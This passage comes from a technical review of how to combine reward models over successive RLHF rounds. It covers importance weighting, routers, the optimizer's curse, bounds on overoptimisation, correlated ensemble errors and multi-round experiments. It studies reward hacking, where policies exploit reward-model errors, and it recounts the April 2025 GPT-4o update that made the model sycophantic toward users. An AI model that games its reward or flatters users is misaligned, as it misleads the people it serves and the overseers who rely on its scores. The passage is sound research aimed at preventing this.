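where y⁺ is again the preferred response. The judges' preferences cancel out of the ratio, because the chance that a judge prefers y⁺ doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. On average, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons from the new policy, so the method needs no new labels.

Importance weighting fits the reward model to the responses that the current policy writes. This matters because a real model can't represent the true reward exactly, so it has to be more accurate on some responses than on others. Suppose that quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can learn only a straight line. The line should slope upwards for a policy that writes responses shorter than 200 words and downwards for one that writes longer responses. If the model could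 represent the true reward exactly, the weights would make no difference with unlimited data.

These weights add noise, because a few comparisons with very large weights can dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound in which doubling the largest possible weight requires four times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate estimates generally need about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. For a pair of independent responses, the divergence is twice that for a single response. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 per response, so reweighting pairs towards it would take about 136,000 comparisons. At a KL divergence of 20 per response, the number is above 10¹⁷. These figures are on the low side,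 because the full theorem, restated in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), guarantees an average relative error of 10% only with at least 10,000 times as many samples.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. With this exponent, a pair that is 17,000 times as likely under the new policy counts only 1% more, and a pair counts double only if it is exp(693) times as likely. They also applied a second kind of smoothing, which made little difference.

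In their simulations, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy. In most runs, the researchers trained a reward model on these labels, optimised the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model on the same labels with new weights, and continued. Each time they retrained it, they also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's responses to the dataset's reference responses.

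| Task and policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Reward model retrained once | Reward model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

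The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows is from a single run. In a timing test, retraining twice increased the total training time by 19%.

Much of the improvement probably did not come from the weights. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. The gap between 67.5% and 68.6% is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Increasing the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect. The researchers didn't report a test of retraining without weights. With weights so close to one, a retrained model may have helped partly because its random errors differed from those the policy had already learned to exploit.

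The experiments reused labels from the starting policy, but a developer who trains in rounds also has comparisons from the current policy, and including them limits the weights. If four batches are equally large and the denominator is the average of the four policies' likelihoods for a pair, the denominator is at least a quarter of the current policy's likelihood, so no weight can exceed 4. Without flattening, though, most old comparisons would get weights near zero. Training would then be close to using the newest batch alone, with almost none of the evidence about invented references that flattened weights keep.

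Importance weighting also requires the likelihood of each response under the policy that wrote it. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid likelihood ratios by giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states. After each policy update, they retrain a small part of the reward model, treating the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But the new labels come from the reward model's own scores, so they add no evidence about what people prefer. If the model confidently overrates a response, this training may reinforce the error. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) instead change how the policy is trained, which they describe as complementary to importance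 weighting.

### Learning which reward model to use

A router is a small model that learns which reward model to use for a prompt or a comparison. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B in repeated rounds of DPO with four reward models. For each batch of prompts, the router chose one reward model, balancing past success on similar prompts against the need to try the others. The resulting policy averaged 76.3% on three reasoning benchmarks. The average was 74.9% with the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, 74.7% with random choices and 73.7% with the mean of the four scores. Differences in the scale of the scores may explain part of the mean's poor result. Training instead on the pairs whose ranking most of the models agreed on gave 75.4%.

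The router learned from the policy's training loss, so it favoured reward models whose labels the policy learned easily. That loss doesn't measure whether the labels were correct, so a reward model that always preferred the longer answer could do well.

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) first trained their router on 50,402 comparisons with human labels. The router learned to predict which of four reward models agreed with each label, given the prompt and both responses. The table shows how often each method picked the response that people preferred. The test sets leave out comparisons that all four models got wrong.

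| Method | Comparisons like the router's training data | A different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Majority vote | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Router | 90.3% | 87.9% |

The router had a large advantage on familiar comparisons but almost none on the other benchmark. The router scored 86.8% on that benchmark's mathematics questions, while one of the four reward models alone scored 90.1%.

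Wu and Lu kept updating the router during policy training, again using the training loss. The final policy's answers beat the starting model's 63.2% of the time on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.9% for the best single reward model and 60.8% for majority voting. Nguyen and colleagues' method reached only 60.5% in this test, so its advantage over a good single model may depend on the set of reward models. *RLAR* (2026) uses a language model as the router and compares it with averaging scores from a pool of 50 reward models. Averaging all 50 gave much worse results than averaging a few of the best.

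These studies chose among ready-made reward models, not successive models from one developer. To route among R₁ to R₄, the developer could train a router on which models agree with the judges on held-out comparisons from every round. The training data must include older comparisons, because the latest batch may not teach the router to choose R₁ for invented references. Unlike a likelihood, the router can learn that R₁ is reliable about invented references whatever the style of the answer. But Wu and Lu's results on the second benchmark suggest that the router may lose much of its advantage when optimisation produces unfamiliar responses.

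The developer also has to decide whether the router chooses a reward model once per prompt or once per comparison. If it chooses once per prompt, the same model scores every response and the unknown constant cancels. But then either R₁ or R₄ has to score both the answer with an invented reference and the clarifying question. Choosing once per comparison allows finer distinctions, but carries the same risk of cycles as weighting each pair separately. Wu and Lu designed their router for DPO and did not test it with methods such as PPO that need a score for every response.

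## What an optimiser does to the errors of a combined score

Optimisation favours the responses that a combined score overrates, so a score can be accurate on average and still mislead the policy. Suppose a score is exactly right for 99% of a policy's responses and far too high for the other 1%. It would do very well on most tests, but best-of-n sampling will select an overrated response whenever it draws at least one. This happens for 28% of prompts with best-of-32 sampling and 92% with best-of-256.

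### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Small, balanced errors have a similar effect. Let S(y) be the combined score of a response and r(y) its true reward, and suppose that the error S(y) − r(y) averages zero for every response. Call the response with the highest score w and the response that is really best b. Then S(w) ≥ S(b), because w won, and r(b) ≥ r(w), because b is best. It follows that

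S(w) − r(w) ≥ S(b) − r(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't affect which response is really best. The left-hand side is the winner's error, so it averages at least zero, and more than zero if a response other than b sometimes wins. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof. The name "optimizer's curse" comes from a 2006 paper in decision analysis.

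When equally good responses are scored with independent, normal errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the highest score is on average 0.56 points too high with two responses, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences in quality reduce this excess only slowly. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option wins 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22.

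If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, they contribute to the top-scoring response's lead over the average in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring of 32 responses scores 2.9 points above the average, but half of that lead is error, so its quality is only about 1.45 points above average.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this rule on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a set of test items. With 16 items, the best-scoring rewrite's true lead over the others was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, and the rule predicted this proportion well. The overestimate grew as the same items were reused. By the end of a run, the score on 16 reused items was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on new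 items, compared with 1 to 5 points when 256 items were used.

Keeping an old reward model in the combination is like reusing a set of test items, because optimisation in round 1 makes responses that R₁ overrates more common, so R₁'s errors on the new policy's responses no longer average zero. To measure the real gain from a round, the developer can ask judges to compare responses from the old and new policies, and keep those comparisons out of every reward model's training data. Hu and Tang used a similar check, with 64 items not used for selection. The check removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

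Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and well calibrated on randomised data, even when it is fitted and evaluated on separate samples. The model is a straight line, so its highest prediction lies at the end of the range, where data are sparse and the true outcome is zero. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers could fail in the same way.

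### A limit on what search can gain from errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far the best of K responses can be overrated. Let e₁ to e_K be the combined score's errors on the K responses, each with mean zero and variance v. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution or, more precisely, that the mean of exp(λeᵢ) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The derivation has four steps.

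1. Because the exponential function is convex, exp(λ × the average of the largest error) is at most the average of exp(λ × the largest error), for any positive λ.
2. The largest of K positive numbers is no larger than their sum, so this average is at most K exp(λ²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This expression is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

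average error of the winner ≤ √(2v log K).

The errors on different responses don't have to be independent. Afrin and Shihab also show that, on average, the winner's true reward is at most twice this amount below that of the best available response.

The bound is loose for a small search. With v = 1 and four responses, it is 1.67 points, while the exact figure for independent normal errors is 1.03. For 1,000 responses, they are 3.72 and 3.24. The bound also grows slowly, so going from 32 responses to 1,024 doubles log K but raises the bound by 41%.

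A similar limit applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if a score has standard deviation σ and no heavier tails than a normal distribution under the reference policy, no training method can raise its average by more than √(2σ² × KL), where KL is the KL divergence from that policy. By the same argument, the average error can rise by at most √(2v × KL), where v is the error's variance. At a KL divergence of 20, the score could overrate a policy's responses by up to 6.3 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.1 for the best of 32.

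Both limits depend on v, the variance of the combined error. When the models' errors average zero, the Bates–Granger weights from the forecasting section minimise v and therefore the bound. But the bound depends on the square root of v, so better weights help less than in forecasting. In the forecasting example with a correlation of 0.5, replacing equal weights with the best ones lowers the bound by only 2%. The developer also needs the variance for the responses that the search draws from, which may differ from the variance on old comparisons.

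### Extreme errors and falling quality

The limits fail if the errors have heavy tails, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no gain in true reward. Suppose that one response in a million has an error of 1,000 points, and that the policy learns to write such responses one time in a hundred. The average score rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the errors were normally distributed, that divergence would let the average error rise by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

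Averaging gives little protection against such errors, but a score with a ceiling, such as the log-sigmoid score, does protect against them.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have this problem. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. A direct search for high-scoring strings of text found nothing more than about 2 points above the average. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could observe only scores and not errors, and it comes from only two reward models.

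Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Under those conditions, the score overestimates the improvement from optimisation, but the responses don't get worse. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause, such as an error that grows as quality declines. A reward model that overrates length makes this kind of error once answers are long enough.

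### How many independent models an average is worth

Suppose that J reward models have errors with the same variance τ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

v = τ² [1/J + ((J − 1)/J) ρ].

An average of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would have the same variance, so this is the effective number of models. With four models and a correlation of 0.65, it is only 1.36. The bound for the best of 32 responses is then 2.26τ, which is 14% below the 2.63τ for a single model. If the four models' errors were independent, the bound would be half the single-model bound.

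| Correlation of the errors | Effective number of models, J = 4 | Bound for K = 32, four models | Bound for K = 32, unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.32τ | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.74τ | 1.32τ |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.08τ | 1.86τ |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.26τ | 2.12τ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.53τ | 2.50τ |

Sampling more responses can cancel the benefit of averaging. When the errors of four models have a correlation of 0.65, the bound for their average with 110 sampled responses equals the bound for a single model with 32. If the errors were independent, reaching that bound would take about a million responses.

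Successive reward models are likely to make correlated errors, because they usually share a base network and their judges often work under similar instructions. If the data is pooled, they also share many of their comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model choose the best of several responses, then had other reward models score its choice. Models that shared its pretrained network also overrated the choice, while models with different pretraining gave it clearly lower scores. Larger models showed the same gap. Training each model only on its own round's comparisons should lower the correlation, but it does not correct errors that come from the base network.

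Even models from different companies share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance by following from it or contradicting it. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulation with independent errors. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by a standard statistical model of judges' errors closed at most 11% of this kind of gap between actual and simulated accuracy, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

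### Why agreement doesn't show that a score is right

A rule that penalises disagreement can respond only to the part of the error that differs between models. Write each model's error as eⱼ = c + uⱼ, where c is the shared error on a response and uⱼ is the model's own error, independent of c and of the other models' errors. Afrin and Shihab show that

- the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
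- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' scores around their mean, is (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Error that the models share adds to the error variance of their average but not to their disagreement. For example, if four models each have a total error variance of 1 and share 90% of it, their average has an error variance of 0.93 and their disagreement is 0.08. If they share none of it, their disagreement is about ten times as high, at 0.75, but their average is safer because its error variance is only 0.25.

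A more sophisticated analysis of the scores cannot solve this. If four models all give a response 5 points, its true reward could be 5, with no errors, or 2, with every model overrating it by 3. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the models or an assumption about what kinds of error they share.

Optimisation tends to lead towards responses of this kind. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of networks estimated their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but were too confident far from their training data. An optimised policy can move into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Kohli found that when all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All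 nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

An outside reward model can help check for errors shared by the combined models, but its own errors can distort the estimate. If it underrates a response, every model in the combination appears to overrate that response, which looks like a shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the average error was 0.625. The estimate was as high as 1.63 with one noisy outside score, and 0.62 with two outside scores whose errors were independent.

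Such independence is hard to find in practice. In one comparison, scores from two outside reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. New human judgments are a better check for open-ended prompts, but if the judges all prefer longer answers than they should, the check will have that error too.

### A test of six ways to combine scores

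In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on five reward models from three families, all released by other developers. Five models make 31 possible panels of one to five members. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the rules on 120 problems, estimated the error variance on 80 and tested the rules on the remaining 120. The table shows how many of the 120 test problems got a correct answer when the full panel chose the best of the 32.

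| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Weights adjusted for shared errors (CARE) | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights that minimise the error variance | 13 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean, and the three highest-scoring rules beat it by only one problem. Random choices would have found about 4 correct answers and perfect choices 44, and all six rules missed most of that possible improvement.

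The rules differed more in how much they inflated the score of the chosen answer. The best single model overrated its chosen answers significantly more than the mean did, and only the variance-minimising weights were no worse than the mean. Compared with using a typical single model, averaging all five reduced this inflation and raised the share of problems for which the chosen answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points.

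An earlier audit by the same researchers found a similar imbalance. Going from one reward model to four reduced the winner's overstatement by 33% for one answer-writing model and 46% for another, but reduced the shortfall in quality from the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Some of the difference may be due to the choice of models, since the researchers tested only one panel of four.

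These results are weak evidence that the rules are equally good. With 120 problems, the 95% interval for the three highest rules runs from 1.7 points worse than the mean to 4.2 points better. The test covered one subject and one answer-writing model, which was right only about 3% of the time. The search stopped at 32 answers, and reinforcement learning searches much harder. The reward models in the panel were also unrelated, so none resembled an R₁ that was never trained on the kind of response the current policy writes.

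Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guarantee about the chosen answer from the measured variance. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 cases they checked. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Old loopholes and forgotten lessons

The errors of successive reward models follow patterns that a formula with one variance and one correlation leaves out. In an invented example, four reward models, one from each round, score responses on a common scale. All four give an honest, fairly good response 1.5 points. The policy can write that response or one alternative:

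- an old loophole, such as a padded answer that R₁ overrates and the later models have learned to mark down;
- a forgotten lesson, such as an invented reference that the first three models score low but R₄, which never saw one in training, scores high;
- a good new kind of answer that R₁ never saw in training.

With four models, the median is the average of the two middle scores.

| Response | Scores from R₁ to R₄ | Take-last | Mean | Median | Minimum |
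|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Old loophole | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten lesson | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Good new kind of answer | −1, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Take-last handles the old loophole and the good new answer correctly, but it scores the invented reference above the honest response. The mean handles the invented reference and the good new answer correctly, but it scores the loophole half a point above the honest response. With β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the loophole's frequency relative to the honest response by exp(5), or about 148. The minimum rules out both bad responses but also the good new answer. Only the median gets all three cases right.

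The mean is less safe against the forgotten lesson than the table suggests. The invented reference loses by only a quarter of a point, so a policy that finds a version R₄ scores above 6 will score higher by using it.

The median works only while the mistaken models are in a minority. Suppose the policy stops inventing references one round earlier, so that neither R₃ nor R₄ is trained on any, and the scores become 0, 0, 5 and 5. The median is 2.5, and the invented reference wins. If the good new kind of answer appears one round later, its scores are −1, −1, 3 and 3. Its median is 1, so it loses to the honest response. In both cases the two older models give low scores, the two newer ones give high scores, and the median favours the wrong response.

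Such majorities can easily form over successive rounds, because each new model trained only on its own batch may have the same gap as R₄. The median then protects against a mistake for a few rounds, but rewards it once most of the models share it.

### How a new signal weakened an old safeguard in GPT-4o

A new reward signal can also cause trouble by reducing the influence of existing ones. OpenAI described such a case after releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

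OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

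OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the new signal scores it 1.5 points above. If the weights add up to one, the honest answer has the higher combined score as long as the new signal's weight is below 40%. Above 40%, the flattering answer has the higher combined score, even though the main signal still scores it 1 point lower.

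With equal weights, each new round reduces the influence of the older reward models. Suppose that R₁ lowers a response's score by 3 points for an invented reference, and every later model raises it by half a point. With four reward models, the average still penalises the invented reference by 0.375 points. With seven the penalty is zero, and with eight the average rewards the invented reference, although none of the earlier models has changed.

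The GPT-4o case differs somewhat from combining successive reward models, because the new signal measured whether users liked a response rather than the quality that the main signal was meant to measure. The update also included several other changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

OpenAI missed the problem because none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early use and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the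 previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. A developer who changes the weights on R₁ to R₄ needs similar tests for each fault that an earlier round corrected, because a fault that returns may barely change an average over ordinary prompts.

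## Pooling the data or combining the models: what experiments over several rounds found

Wolf and colleagues simulated four full rounds and tested whether a developer should pool the comparisons, combine the reward models or rely on the newest batch. They also tested where the policy should start each round.

### Four simulated rounds

The simulation used AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for testing methods that learn from feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The reward models being tested had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. A new reward model then learned from the labels in five passes through the data, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

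Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's responses to 2,000 new prompts with both the reward model and the gold model. They mainly plot the gold score against the KL divergence from the base policy, the fine-tuned model from which the first round began. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one processor and the gold scoring took another 18, which limited the size of the models. Most set-ups had eight runs with different random seeds. The baseline, which used only the newest comparisons and the newest reward model, had four, so its results are less certain than those of the other methods.

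### Newest, sampled or pooled comparisons

To compare ways of using the data, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the base policy in every round and optimised it against the newest reward model alone. In round 4, depending on the method, that reward model was trained on the 1,000 newest comparisons, on 1,000 drawn equally from all four batches, or on all 4,000.

All three methods did much better than a single round. The first-round policy's gold score collapsed at KL divergences above about 200 and fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies kept positive scores there. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, with a clear lead at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling was slightly better than using the newest batch. The three methods already ranked in this order in the second round. Sampling each prompt at most once helped a little at KL divergences between 100 and 250.

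The sampled set contained responses from as many policies as the pooled set but was no larger than the newest batch, and it did only slightly better than that batch. Most of pooling's advantage therefore seems to come from having four times as many comparisons. At least in this simulation, replacing three quarters of the newest batch with older comparisons did no harm.

The gains shrank each round and levelled off after the third round. The amount of data alone would produce some of this slowdown, since the second batch doubles the pooled dataset but the fourth enlarges it by only a third.

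The researchers also compared the full distribution of each reward model's scores with the gold model's, because an average can hide large errors among the highest-scoring responses. They standardised both sets of scores and measured the distance between the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, this distance grew again once the policy had moved far beyond the responses in the reward model's training data, and it grew fastest in the first round.

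In the final round, the distance stayed small for the reward model trained on the newest batch alone, even though pooling led to better policies. The distance can miss errors that matter to a policy because it doesn't compare the gold model's and reward model's scores for each response. If the gold model scores two responses 1 and 3, and the reward model scores them 3 and 1, the score distributions are identical.

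### Combining the four reward models

The alternative to pooling was to combine the reward models from all four rounds, each trained on a different batch. With 70-million-parameter reward models, score averaging and parameter averaging both led to much better policies in round 4 than in round 1, but neither did significantly better than take-last. All the methods, including pooling, gave similar gold scores up to a KL divergence of about 50. Score averaging and parameter averaging differed only at medium KL divergences. Since the combination methods performed similarly, Wolf and colleagues suggest choosing the one that needs the least computation.

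The study found no significant difference, but with so few runs it could easily have missed a moderate advantage over take-last. When comparing eight runs with four, a difference in average gold score has to be about 1.4 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level.

Combining worked better with larger reward models. At 160 million parameters, score averaging and the worst-case score improved the most, and by round 4 they performed almost as well as pooling. This is the study's best evidence for combining models, but it comes from only two sizes, both tiny by commercial standards. Larger reward models also generally lead to less overoptimisation, so there may have been less of it for pooling to prevent.

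The scale of the scores may also have affected these results. The paper's appendices describe standardising scores when comparing reward models with the gold model, but not when combining reward models. If the researchers combined raw scores, differences in spread and offset between the models may have distorted both the average and the worst-case score.

### One model with all the data or four with a quarter each

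The four averaged models had learned from 4,000 labels in total. At the smaller size, though, their average did about as well as take-last, which used a single model trained on 1,000 labels, so averaging evidently made poor use of the other 3,000.

A simple approximation shows why this can happen with small batches. Suppose that a reward model trained on n comparisons has a random error with variance V/n, which depends on the particular comparisons in its batch, and a systematic error b/n, which any model trained on so few comparisons would have. The mean squared errors are then

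- four models with n comparisons each, averaged: V/(4n) + (b/n)²
- one model with 4n comparisons: V/(4n) + (b/(4n))²

Averaging reduces the random error as much as pooling does but leaves the systematic error unchanged. If V/n is 1 and b/n is 0.5, the mean squared error is 88% higher with averaging than with pooling, but the difference falls to 1.3% when the batches are 70 times as large. A larger pretrained network often needs fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would make b smaller and may be why averaging did better at 160 million parameters.

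Commercial batches can be that large. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of over 70,000 per batch. At that size, a developer who averages separate models may lose much less than the simulation suggests. But the approximation assumes that all four batches contain the same kinds of responses. In practice, R₁'s batch contains no examples of the kinds of responses that first appeared in round 3, however large the batch was.

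A pooled model would still benefit from more data. According to the scaling rule that Aouad and colleagues found, quadrupling the data raises the peak gold score by about 10% starting from 1,000 comparisons and about 6% starting from 70,000.

The simulation also favoured pooling because the gold model never changed, so every old label remained correct. In the earlier example of estimating a preference from four rounds, this corresponds to a shift of zero, where weighting all rounds equally is best. The study therefore provides no evidence about pooling after new instructions or a change in people's preferences.

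The policy also restarted from the same point in every round. At the beginning of round 4, it wrote responses like those in the first batch, so the oldest comparisons were relevant again. They would be less relevant to a policy that continued from the end of round 3.

### Where the policy starts each round

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for training the policy in each new round: the base policy, the previous round's final policy, and a policy whose parameters lie on a straight line between those two. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable, and neither alternative reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence.

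When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that restarted each round, with reward models also trained on sampled data, improved every time. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied after prolonged optimisation. A better reward model can't do much to improve a policy that almost never writes a good response, because it has so few good responses to reward.

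Performance improved steadily on average when the two policies were interpolated, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. Interpolation worked better with larger reward models, and the researchers think it might match restarting after more rounds.

By the end of round 4, the policies that continued had also trained for 24,000 PPO steps, compared with 6,000 for a policy restarted for that round. Stopping each round earlier might have prevented much of the damage, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. But a real developer has no gold score and would need new human judgments to know when to stop.

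A developer who restarts the policy from the base policy needs a reward model that reflects the comparisons from every earlier round. In the earlier example, the policy stopped inventing references after the first round, so a reward model trained only on the fourth batch never learns that invented references are bad. A policy restarted from the base policy will invent references again, and the newest reward model may not penalise them.

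### What developers have reported

Developers of chat models have published few controlled tests of pooling. In one, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, each with a reward model trained on a different set of helpfulness comparisons. The sets were equally large. One had about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other had about 15,000 from each of three sources: this early data, responses that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and responses from policies trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

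In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, a mixture did slightly better than an equal amount of the newest data alone. Bai and colleagues compared a mixture with an equal amount of the oldest data alone, and the mixture again did better.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on the pooled data, agreed with the judges on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early data, 70% from the selected responses and 67% from the RLHF policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so a pooled model's overall accuracy can be higher than its accuracy on the current policy's responses. Developers should therefore measure accuracy separately for each round.

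Pooling has an advantage when batches cover different goals. Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on only helpfulness or only harmlessness comparisons, and each did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. If one round collects mostly harmlessness data, averaging scores gives that round's model equal weight on ordinary requests, where it may prefer the worse response. A model trained on both kinds can learn which standard applies to which request. Uneven mixtures hurt larger models less. Giving harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

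For *Llama 2*, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it thought the conflict between these goals might confuse a single model. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. During PPO, Meta used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. For each goal, Meta added new batches of comparisons to the earlier ones and trained on the growing set. Accuracy was still rising with more data at the end of the project.

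Meta made five successive versions of the policy, each starting from the base model, and always used the best reward model available at the time. Up to the third version, it trained each policy only on the highest-scoring responses from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, so restarting from the base model doesn't prevent forgetting if the training data come only from the latest round. Meta then added the best responses from all previous versions and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

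Meta could check for such losses without extra judging. Both the new policy and the previous one wrote responses for the next batch of comparisons, so the judges' choices also showed which policy was better.

In the six rounds that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes, Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons available, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. This makes sense if the policy no longer shows its old faults. The reward model still has to recognise those faults in case they return, while the policy has more to learn from the kinds of responses it writes now. Meta also made the prompts more complex as the model improved, so the early batches probably contain most of the comparisons for simple prompts.

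*RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for training in rounds, also adds each new batch to all the earlier data. These reports document a common practice, but they don't compare it with combining reward models from different rounds.

### Updating the reward model without new human labels

Collecting human comparisons in every round is expensive. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step method that replaces them with comparisons between successive versions of the policy.

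1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, the original reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting preferences.
2. The policies from before and after this training both answer another set of prompts. The method labels the newer policy's response as the better one.
3. It discards pairs in which the original reward model scores the newer response much lower than the older one. The cut-off is one standard deviation of the older responses' scores.
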